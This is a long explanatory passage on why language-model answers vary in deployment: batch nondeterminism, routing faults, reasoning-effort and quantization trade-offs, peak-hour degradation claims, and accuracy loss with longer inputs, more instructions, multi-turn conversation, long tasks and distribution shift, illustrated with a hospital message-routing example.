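An unchanged average is less reassuring when each answer concerns a particular person or product. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) had Gemma 4 31B judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met regulatory requirements, labelling each case satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times each, with eight programs sending requests at once. With batch-invariant code, all 350 outputs matched those from a run that handled one request at a time. With standard code and no other change, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label changed on five.

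If the hospital's model behaved like this, it could send the same message to urgent care on a quiet Sunday and to appointments on a busy Monday. The day's accuracy might not change, since other messages would move the opposite way. But if a patient complained and an engineer reran the message, the model might choose the right desk, and the engineer couldn't reproduce the mistake. The risk is smaller if the model writes only the name of a desk, because it has few tokens to get wrong.

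### What repeatable answers cost

The simplest way to make answers independent of load is to process one request at a time, as the hospital's server did in the queueing example, so that the batch size is always one. But this gives up the gain from batching and wastes most of the chip's capacity.

Batch-invariant code keeps the batches but always adds numbers in the same order, even when another order would be faster. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from a smaller model, with 8 billion weights. They took 26 seconds with standard code, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later that month, the developers of the serving program SGLang reported a smaller cost in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. Researchers have since tried to avoid most of it:

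| Test | What it measured | Batch-invariant code | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 short answers | 62% longer | None |
| LMSYS | Time to finish 256 requests | 34% longer on average | None |
| Gond and colleagues | Tokens a second for 11 requests, one of which must be repeatable | 415 instead of 931 | 911 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time for one pass that writes a token for each of 32 requests | 88.4 ms instead of 19.4 ms | 32.6 ms |
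| Suzuki | Time for 350 requests from eight senders | 18% longer | None |
| Xin and colleagues | Time per output token | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long |

LLM-42, a newer method from Gond and colleagues, writes tokens at full speed and then checks them in groups of a fixed size, so that the order of additions in the check never varies. If a token fails the check, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the corrected token. LLM-42 checks only requests that need repeatable answers, whereas a single such request forces SGLang to use the slower code for the whole batch.

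CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt alone and fills empty places in the writing batch with dummy entries. This works because most of the standard code gives a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same.

DETENT, from Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast code but fixes the few settings that a server would otherwise choose based on the batch. Someone has to tune these settings to the expected traffic. In one test, settings tuned for short chats made a model take 4.17 times as long per token on long documents. Xin and colleagues compared DETENT with their own adaptation of LLM-42. DETENT answered faster even when only 2% of requests had to be repeatable, but LLM-42 had slightly higher throughput on long documents processed in bulk when that share was 20% or less. Since each team tested its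 own method, an operator should repeat the comparison on its own traffic before choosing.

Even a modest slowdown can make response times much longer on a busy server. If the server that can complete 10 requests a second receives eight, the mean time to an answer is 0.5 seconds. This rises to 0.9 seconds if each request takes 10% longer to process, and to 2.1 seconds if each takes 18% longer. At 25%, the server has no spare capacity and the queue grows without limit.

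Repeatability also has limits. When Suzuki moved the whole process to a different model of GPU, 34 of 776 labels changed. On the original GPU, lowering the number of prompt tokens processed per pass made outputs vary again under simultaneous requests, even with the batch-invariant code. Repeatability doesn't make answers correct, but when an answer changes, the operator knows that something in the system or the input has changed too. A hospital may want repeatability for investigating complaints and testing updates, but not need it for every message.

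### Faults that spread with the traffic

Large services run many copies of a model, and software called a load balancer decides which copy handles each request. If one group of servers is faulty, the damage depends on how many requests that group receives. A change in traffic can therefore lower the quality of answers even if the model and the fault stay the same.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such case. On 5 August 2025, the company began mistakenly sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more ordinary requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished applying it to its own services by 16 September.

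The harm was uneven because once the wrong kind of server had handled a user's request, the system tended to send that user's later requests to the same place. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some of them received poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look contradictory.

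Another fault in the same period depended on batch size and, unlike ordinary rounding, made the answers worse. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. At certain batch sizes and with certain model settings, this method could return completely wrong results and drop the most probable one. A workaround had hidden the problem, but after engineers removed that workaround in late August, the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

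Anthropic gave several reasons why its tests missed these problems. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so the final score barely changed. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Two other faults overlapped with the routing error and produced different symptoms on different systems. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to a routine load-balancing change.

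The early stage was hard to detect. Suppose the wrong servers answered correctly 20 percentage points less often. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of roughly one point, so it could not detect this. At 16%, the fall would be 3.2 points, which such a test would probably detect, but only if its questions passed through the same load balancer as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

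The hospital could have a similar problem with an extra server that it starts on Monday mornings. If that server loads an old list of desks, some of Monday's messages will go to the wrong desk, even though the main server passes its tests. The errors would rise and fall with the load, so staff might conclude that the model doesn't work well during busy periods. They could find the real cause by sending the same test messages to each server separately.

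### Trading quality for speed

Some methods of serving more people are known to risk lower quality, and an operator may accept that risk deliberately. One such method is **lower reasoning effort**. Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a setting controls how much they write. Shorter reasoning saves time and memory. If the output is much longer than the prompt, halving the output cuts the total memory use over all passes to about a quarter, because the request holds half as much memory for half as long.

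**Compressed (quantized) weights** use fewer bytes per number. For the model with 70 billion weights in the previous section, going from two bytes per weight to one would free 70 GB and raise the limit on four chips from 67 long requests to 93. But the model would then calculate with slightly different weights, and its errors may not cancel out as they did in the maths test, so the operator has to measure the loss in accuracy on its own task.

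**Smaller fallback models** shorten waits but make more errors. On Monday mornings, the hospital receives 160 more messages an hour than it can sort. Suppose it sends these to a smaller model that sorts 85% of messages correctly, compared with 92.5% for the main model. Over three hours, the smaller model would handle 480 messages and misdirect about 36 more of them than the main model would have. The hospital would avoid the 40-minute backlog, but whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the extra errors involve urgent messages.

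The effects of such choices can be hard to predict. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in its products:

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Software cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper and faster resumption | A bug kept clearing it on every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
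| A new instruction told Claude to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter output | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

The first change deliberately traded some quality for speed. Anthropic's own tests had found that medium effort gave slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could choose a higher setting in Claude Code, but most kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported that subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan could not change the effort setting in some of Anthropic's other products. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off and reversed it.

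The other two changes caused harm that Anthropic had not expected. In several weeks of testing, it had found no problem with the instruction to write less. Engineers found the 3% drop only later, when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. The bug in the second change affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions where engineers might have noticed it. InfoQ (2026) noted that Anthropic's staff had also been using different versions of the tool from those the public used.

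The changes overlapped and affected different users, so together they looked like a general decline. The model's weights had not changed, and developers who used the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

### The dispute over busy hours

While these problems continued, some users suspected a different cause. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), much of the speculation was that Anthropic had weakened Claude to control costs or free computing capacity for other models, including one called Mythos. A more specific suspicion is that providers weaken their models at peak hours.

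The best-known evidence is Stella Laurenzo's published audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, Laurenzo found that the depth of Claude's reasoning was fairly steady through the day until Anthropic began hiding the reasoning text in March 2026. After that, it varied more and was lowest at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time. Laurenzo took this as a sign that Anthropic was allocating reasoning according to load.

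Factors other than load could explain the result. Once Anthropic hid the reasoning text, Laurenzo could only estimate its length, so the measurement method changed at the same time as the result. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort that week. People may use the tool for different work at different hours, and ordinary sessions cannot separate the effect of the hour from that of the task. OpenClawEco, a news site, reported that the same audit found shallower reasoning outside peak hours overall, which is the opposite of what one would expect if heavy load made reasoning shallower.

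Anthropic denies the accusation. It wrote in its 2025 postmortem that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". In April 2026, it told Axios that the change in default effort had nothing to do with a shortage of computing capacity or with Mythos. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News that hiding the reasoning text affected only the display, not how much the model could reason.

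The company's denial fits much of what users noticed. A lower default effort makes answers worse at all hours, and a routing fault can unintentionally make them worse on busy days. But outsiders cannot see how the company allocates its servers, so they currently cannot verify the denial.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, came closer to a proper test. From August to October 2025, they gave a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours. It scored 63% on average over 6,930 answers. They found daily and weekly patterns that made up about 20% of the variation in the score, with a gap of 14 percentage points between the highest and lowest points of the combined pattern. They suggested that OpenAI's handling of heavy load might be the cause, but noted that they had not shown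 this.

Their evidence for the patterns themselves is also weak. Scores on single answers varied so much that an average of ten would typically be off by about eight points by chance. The analysis tested nearly 90 possible frequencies, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, so about four would pass by luck. Six peaks passed, and none was at exactly 24 hours. The analysis also covered only one physics problem, so we can't tell from it whether the model did worse on other tasks.

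A more decisive test would send the same large set of questions with known answers at busy and quiet hours, in random order and with identical settings. Using the same questions removes the effect of people doing different work at different hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 67%, the test would need about 3,800 answers from each period, or somewhat fewer if it compares the two periods question by question. Such a test is affordable, since Suzuki made thousands of calls to commercial models, many with very long prompts, for $1,291.

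Outsiders cannot observe the load, but they can record the time to the first token, which usually rises when a service is busy. They should also record the length of the reasoning where the provider reports it. The test should run for several weeks and include public holidays, when fewer people are working during the usual busy hours. It should compare busy and quiet periods within the same day, because the date in a model's hidden instructions can also change its score. As a control, the testers could send the same questions on the same schedule to a model on their own server, with a constant load.

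Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Result at busy hours | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answers vary more, but accuracy stays the same | Rounding |
| Errors begin on a particular date and cluster in certain conversations | A faulty group of servers |
| Accuracy falls whenever the service is busy, and reasoning gets shorter | Lower reasoning effort |
| Accuracy falls whenever the service is busy, but reasoning keeps its length | Compressed weights or a smaller model |

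The testers would have to use the same product as the people who complain. All three changes in spring 2026 affected Claude Code but not the API, so a test that used only the API would have missed them. A provider could settle the matter faster by letting an independent evaluator replay identical requests on its servers at different loads and inspect the rules that determine which model and settings each request gets.

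## What happens when each request asks for more

Individual requests can also require more work. The hospital's model might have to read a patient's whole correspondence, follow additional routing rules for each new clinic, process patients' answers to follow-up questions, or carry out a chain of steps, such as checking a record, drafting a reply and booking an appointment. Larger requests take more memory and time, and can make answers less accurate even when the server has no other work.

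To measure this, researchers change one quantity and keep the underlying problem the same. Otherwise, accuracy might drop only because longer documents come with harder questions. The best-known experiments date from 2025. Newer models have beaten many of the scores from those experiments, but the designs remain useful, and several teams have since tested newer models in similar ways.

### Longer input

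Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 language models by placing a sentence that answers a question inside a long text. The company, which works on retrieval for AI applications, kept the question and that sentence the same while varying the amount of surrounding text. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. Accuracy fell as the text grew, even on questions that the models answered well in short texts, and it fell faster when the answer sentence had less in common with the question.

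Similar but wrong passages, known as distractors, made the task harder. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, the researchers added sentences about advice from a professor or the worst advice from a classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer texts.

In another test, models answered 306 questions about past chats using either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All of them did better with the short version. Letting a model reason first raised both scores but left a gap. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a model with the full history also has to find the relevant parts.

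*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) tested five newer models on descriptions of an invented world, so that they could not know the answers from training. All five recalled 98% to 100% of the facts from inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash recalled 93% to 100%, depending on the layout of the text, and Claude Sonnet 5 recalled 67% to 87%. Recall fell at a much shorter length for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which at 128,000 tokens recalled 82% to 87% in three layouts but only 38% in plain text. Each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times, so small differences mean little.

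Many failures were refusals. When Eliav asked the models to confirm a false statement, such as the wrong width for a star, Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. No model invented an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about missing facts, although a model that declined every question would also pass that test. For the hospital, a refusal is safer than sending a message to the wrong desk, but staff then have to sort the message by hand.

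Longer text might hurt a language model's performance because the model has to divide its attention across the whole input. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave this explanation in May 2025, The Decoder reported. Attention is the calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, using weights that add up to 1. Suppose the relevant token gets 10,000 times as much weight as any other. It receives half of the total weight among 10,000 tokens and 9% among 100,000. In the shorter text, a distractor with the same weight as the relevant token would reduce that token's share from a half to a third.

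This arithmetic holds for one attention step, but a model has many, and training can make relevant tokens stand out more. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because Chroma found that models did better when the surrounding sentences were shuffled, even though the text was just as long. Chroma did not claim to know why. The evidence on distractors is stronger, because the researchers compared the same question with and without them.

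A patient's file may contain a lot that is irrelevant to their latest message. If someone who has written about prescriptions for a year now reports chest pain, the system could send the new message to the prescriptions desk because of the old ones. The hospital can check for this by having the system sort the same messages with and without the patient's history.

### More instructions at once

In the IFScale benchmark, a model is told to write a business report using every word on a list, exactly as given. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) raised the number of required words from 10 to 500 while keeping the task and the type of instruction the same. They scored the share of required words that appeared in the report.

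When asked to include 500 listed words in their responses, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. The strongest reasoning models were nearly perfect with lists of up to 150 words or more before declining. Others declined steadily as the lists grew, and the weakest quickly fell to between 7% and 15%. Most errors were omissions, and with lists of moderate length, the models missed more words from the end than from the beginning. Longer lists also slowed some models down. OpenAI's o4-mini took 12 seconds with 10 words and 436 seconds with 250.

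Those scores are out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test on three of the original models and found similar curves. Newer models reached 100% at 500 words, so the company, which sells software for monitoring AI, made the list longer:

| Model | Result with longer lists |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000 |
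| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half at 5,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000, then often spent its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000, then got worse and sometimes declined the task |

Whether a current model can handle 80 rules may depend on the test. In a different test, Eliav had models write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word limit, a set number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. An essay passed only if it met every rule.

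| Number of rules | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 if each rule stayed as easy as at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 83% | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 31% | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 160 | 0% | 0% | 36% |

The stricter scoring explains part of the difference from IFScale. A model that meets each of 80 independent rules 98% of the time meets 98% of them on average, but it meets all 80 only about 20% of the time (0.98⁸⁰). The last column of the table shows the same calculation based on Sonnet 5's score at 10 rules. Sonnet 5's actual scores fell much faster, so it must also have met individual rules less often as the list grew. One possible reason is that some rules make others harder to meet. For example, a short essay that must include dozens of particular words has less room for everything else.

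*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) also required models to meet all constraints together. Across 15 models, performance became unreliable beyond five or six constraints. Constraints on structure failed about twice as fast as constraints on wording.

How much of a document each rule covers also affects performance. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asked models to draft documents and varied the number of rules while keeping the topics and outlines the same. When each rule applied to one section, GPT-5.5's score on short documents fell only from 97% with the fewest rules to 93% with the most. Claude Fable 5 fell from 92% to 81%, and the small GPT-5 nano from 71% to 47%. When the rules applied to the whole document, GPT-5.5 scored about 72%, even though there were far fewer rules. Another model judged whether some of the rules were followed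 and did not always agree with human reviewers, so small gaps between models are uncertain.

Published limits therefore range from five instructions to 5,000, depending on the model, the kind of instruction and the scoring. The hospital needs to choose the score that fits its task. The model may need only one or two of its 80 routing rules to sort a message, so the share of rules it applies correctly is a reasonable measure. A reply to a patient may have to be in the right language, under 100 words and free of any diagnosis. It fails if it misses any of these requirements, so the hospital should count the replies that meet them all.

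The position of rules in a prompt can affect how well a model follows them. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), all seven models followed a rule less well the later it came in the list. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), summarising other research, reports that repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored joint compliance to 90–100%. But Eliav found that moving the rules from the system's standing instructions to the user's message helped two of five models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the other, so an operator has to test such changes on its own model.

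### More conversation turns

People often leave details out of a request and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems. The total information stayed the same, and the researchers scored the answers with each task's usual test.

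Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when a model received an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when it received the full instruction at once. The models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces together as a list, so the change in wording explains little of the loss. Performance fell even though conversations had an advantage, since a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

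Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. The score a model reached in its best tenth of runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem, but less consistently. In a smaller experiment with two models, the effect appeared even when the instruction came in only two parts.

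*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., September 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points on a 100-point scale, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. The problem is smaller in the newer models but remains. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so comparisons within each experiment are safer than comparisons between the two.

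The loss also appears in systems that search documents before answering. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions into conversations and tested ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest. In the second case, the search may miss a detail the user gave two messages earlier.

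Laban and colleagues observed that models often proposed a full answer too soon, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on that answer after the user had supplied the missing facts. Li and colleagues tested whether these early guesses caused most of the loss in performance by replacing all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and generating the final answer again. The average gain was only 2.7 points, which suggests that they did not.

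The average combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calling other software and fell by 13 on coding, where the earlier replies may have contained useful work. On tasks graded pass or fail, deleting the model's earlier replies turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. Early guesses can therefore seriously hurt later performance, but deleting everything the model has written is a poor general remedy.

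Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model misreads what the user wants rather than lacking the ability to do the task. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report a training result that fits this view in *Found in Conversation*. They trained small models to answer in conversation as the models already did when given the full instruction, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance without learning from a stronger model.

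Operators who cannot retrain a model can restate the user's information. When Laban and colleagues added a final message that repeated every piece, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it received the full instruction at once. Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn raised the score only to 65%. To add a final summary, the operator must know when the user has finished, which is difficult in an open conversation but easy with a fixed set of questions. The hospital could ask a patient three questions and then send the original message and all the answers to the model as a new request.

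### Longer tasks

A task with many steps gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If it completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is

success = *p*ᵗ

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

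If the hospital's model takes ten steps to deal with each message and gets 99% of steps right, it will make at least one mistake on about 960 of the 10,000 messages it receives each day. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth would let the model do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on long tasks made of simple steps. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Only the number of turns grew, while the knowledge required, the plan and the difficulty of each step stayed the same. The researchers scored each update separately and also recorded whether the model had made any mistake so far.

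Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of a flawless run within 15 turns. In a separate test, the researchers gave models that could reason many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, these 2025 scores correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference of less than 0.2 points per step goes with an 18-fold difference in length.

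### When the formula is wrong

The formula assumes that accuracy per step never changes and that any mistake ruins the task. Real systems can do better or worse than it predicts.

Error correction makes long tasks more likely to succeed. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and a check catches nine in ten of these mistakes in time to fix them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. A program can do this by running tests on its own code. The gain depends on the check catching mistakes the model would miss. If the model checks its own work and overlooks half of its errors, the chance rises only to 61%.

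Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's errors lead to more errors. They edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were. Large models without reasoning were nearly perfect after a correct history but did worse after a faulty one. This is strong evidence that a model's own errors can cause later ones, because the researchers changed the errors directly and kept the number of turns the same.

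Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps that follow a correct step, but on 50% of steps that follow a wrong one. Over a long task, about 2% of its steps will be wrong, instead of the 1% expected if earlier mistakes had no effect, and the mistakes will tend to cluster. The chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is still 37%, because the higher error rate applies only after a mistake. The extra mistakes harm tasks that can tolerate an occasional error, because a check now has to catch several mistakes in a row.

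Accuracy can also fall simply because the record grows longer. If the error rate rises steadily from 1% to 3% over 100 steps, the chance of a flawless run is 13%, compared with 37% if the rate stays at 1%. A deployer who measured accuracy only on the first few steps would miss the decline.

Errors can also cluster because some tasks are harder than others, and then the formula underestimates how many runs will be flawless. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the rest. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks without a mistake, because all its errors are in the harder half. The hospital would want to know which messages are in the harder half.

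When the Qwen3 models tested by Sinha and colleagues reasoned before each answer, errors inserted into the history no longer affected them, even when the whole history was wrong. Reasoning did not prevent the losses Laban and colleagues found in conversation, where two reasoning models did about as badly as the others. Each turn of Sinha's adding exercise states exactly what to do next, whereas in a conversation the model has to combine new facts with old ones and notice which of its assumptions no longer hold.

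### What to plot before deployment

Overall accuracy can hide a problem with large requests, just as it hid the one with unusual messages. If 2% of the hospital's requests include very long histories and the model sorts only 60% of them correctly instead of 92.5%, the overall figure falls by just 0.65 points. A deployer should therefore plot accuracy against each kind of workload, up to the highest value it expects in use:

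| Plot accuracy against | Keep the same | Score | Highest value for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | The question and the relevant passage | Correct, wrong and declined answers | The longest patient history |
| Number of instructions | The message and the kinds of rule | Share of rules met, and share of answers that meet them all | The rules of all the clinics together |
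| Number of turns | The total information | Average accuracy, and the gap between good and bad runs | The longest exchange with a patient |
| Number of steps | The difficulty of each step | Share of steps correct, and share of tasks completed correctly | The longest chain from message to booking |

Each point on the plot should use the same test cases. In Eliav's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash appeared to improve from 90% to 100% when the input doubled, but the longer input came with different questions. A fixed set of 20 questions showed no improvement. The deployer also needs enough cases at each point. At 90% accuracy, about 400 cases give a margin of error of three percentage points.

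The plots should also include combinations, because a long history, many rules and several turns often arrive together. Testing every combination would take a lot of work, but the hospital can test the largest requests it expects and compare them with ordinary ones. If accuracy drops below an acceptable level at some length, the hospital can keep requests shorter than that, send only the relevant part of a patient's history, or include only the relevant clinic's rules with each message. For long tasks, it can add a check before any step that is hard to undo, such as cancelling an appointment.

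## Why accuracy falls outside the original scope

When a model moves to new clinics, users or tasks, its accuracy can fall even if every request is short and the server is nearly idle. This drop has four common causes, and several can occur at once. The mix of easy and hard cases may change, some inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, the model may rely on cues that hold only in the original setting, or the right answers may change.

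### A different mix of cases

The hospital's model sorts 95% of routine messages correctly but only 70% of unusual ones, which make up a tenth of its traffic. If they make up half of the new clinics' traffic, overall accuracy there will be

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

Accuracy falls from 92.5% to 82.5%, although the model is unchanged and no worse at either kind of message. At 10,000 messages a day, it would misdirect 1,750 instead of 750. A change in the mix can also raise accuracy, which would be 94.5% at a clinic where only 2% of messages are unusual.

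The hospital can predict this effect before the move if it knows the share of unusual messages at the clinics. The prediction is less certain than the original score because it depends more on the 70% figure, which came from only 100 messages. The prediction's 95% interval runs from about 78% to 87%.

The prediction can also fail if the categories are too broad. Suppose two thirds of the main hospital's unusual messages describe several problems at once, and the model sorts 80% of these correctly. The other third are in broken English, and it sorts 50% of these correctly, so its accuracy on all unusual messages is 70%. If the proportions are reversed at the clinics, accuracy on unusual messages there is 60%, and overall accuracy is 77.5% instead of the predicted 82.5%.

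### Inputs unlike any in the training data

For some inputs, the hospital has no old accuracy figure to reweight. If a children's clinic joins the system, parents will write about babies to a model trained only on data from adults. Training fits a model's outputs to its examples and does little to determine how the model responds to inputs unlike them.

For example, suppose a model predicts the length of an appointment from the number of words in the patient's message, *w*, and all the training messages had 20 to 100 words. Two rules might fit them about equally well:

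Rule A: minutes = 5 + 0.1 × *w*

Rule B: minutes = 5 + 0.1 × *w* + (*w* − 20)(*w* − 100)/3,200

Between 20 and 100 words, the two rules never differ by more than half a minute. For a message of 500 words, rule A predicts 55 minutes and rule B predicts 115. The hospital could not find out which rule to trust by testing them on messages of ordinary length. A message sorter has the same problem, and unless its makers added a way to decline, it will assign any text to one of the four desks.

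### Cues that hold only in the original setting

A model learns to use whatever predicts the labels in its training data, even details unrelated to the task. Suppose the main hospital's website asks for a phone number only from patients who need a reply the same day. Most messages with a phone number then belong with urgent care, and the model learns to send them there. The new clinics ask everyone for a phone number, so the model sends far too many of their messages to urgent care.

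More testing at the main hospital would not reveal this, because the cue works there. The hospital could delete the phone numbers from a set of old messages and count how many of those messages the model then sends to a different desk, though this method works only for cues that somebody has thought of.

### Different right answers

At the clinic with its own wound nurse, the same message should go to the nurse instead of urgent care. Suppose wound messages make up 4% of the clinic's traffic and the model sends 95% of them to urgent care, as it learned to do. Accuracy at the clinic is then 3.8 percentage points lower than it would be under the main hospital's rules. More training data from the main hospital would make the model send these messages to the wrong desk more consistently.

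If the evaluators score the clinic's messages by the main hospital's rules, they will see no drop.

### A limit on how much error can grow

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on a model's error in a new setting. It applies to models that answer yes or no, so suppose the hospital's model only has to decide whether a message is urgent. The new error is at most the old error, plus a distance between the two sets of inputs, plus the combined error of the best single model for both settings:

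ε′(*h*) ≤ ε(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

Here *h* is the model, ε(*h*) is its error rate in the old setting and ε′(*h*) is its error rate in the new one.

The **distance**, *d*, can be measured without labels. It is twice the largest change, between the old messages and the new ones, in how often any two models of the same general form as *h* disagree. If one pair disagrees on 5% of old messages and 35% of new ones, and no pair shows a larger change, ½*d* is 30 percentage points.

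The **combined error**, λ, is the smallest total error that a single model of that form can have across the two settings. If the model with the smallest total is wrong on 5% of old messages and 8% of new ones, λ is 13%.

The proof compares *h* with the best single model, *h\**. In the new setting, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½*d* more often there than in the old setting. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the formula.

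A different mix of cases or unfamiliar inputs can increase *d*, while λ increases when the right answer for the same input differs between the two places. If wound messages are 4% of the traffic in both places but are urgent in only one, every model that sees only the text must get each such message wrong in one place or the other, so λ is at least 4%.

With an old error of 7.5%, the example gives a limit of 7.5% + 30% + 13% = 50.5%. The true error might be 17.5%, but the formula guarantees only that the model will do about as well as a coin toss. It is often this loose, for several reasons:

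- The distance depends on the worst pair of models, which may have little to do with the one in use. Suppose every message from the new clinics has a different footer. If the models are flexible enough to recognise it, some pair will agree on all the old messages and disagree on all the new ones. Then ½*d* is 100 points, even if the hospital's own model ignores footers.
- Calculating λ requires labels from the new setting, which the hospital may not have. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small in the cases where anyone would want to reuse a model.
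- The hospital has to estimate *d* from samples, which adds a further term, 4√((2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ))/*m*). Here *m* is the number of messages from each setting, δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails, and *v* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models are.

For a simple linear model with 49 inputs, *v* is 50. With 10,000 messages from each setting and a 5% risk, the sampling term alone is 126 percentage points, so the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out. Reducing the term to five points would take about 11 million messages from each setting. At 1,000 messages a day, the main hospital would need 30 years to collect its share. Large neural networks are far more flexible than this model.

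Ben-David and colleagues chose their distance over the usual L1 distance because L1 counts every difference between two data sets, including those that no model of the given form could respond to, and nobody can estimate it accurately from limited samples of arbitrary data. The formula is still useful for reasoning about a move. If λ is large, no single model suits both places, and the hospital needs separate models or has to include the clinic each message came from in the model's input.

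### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

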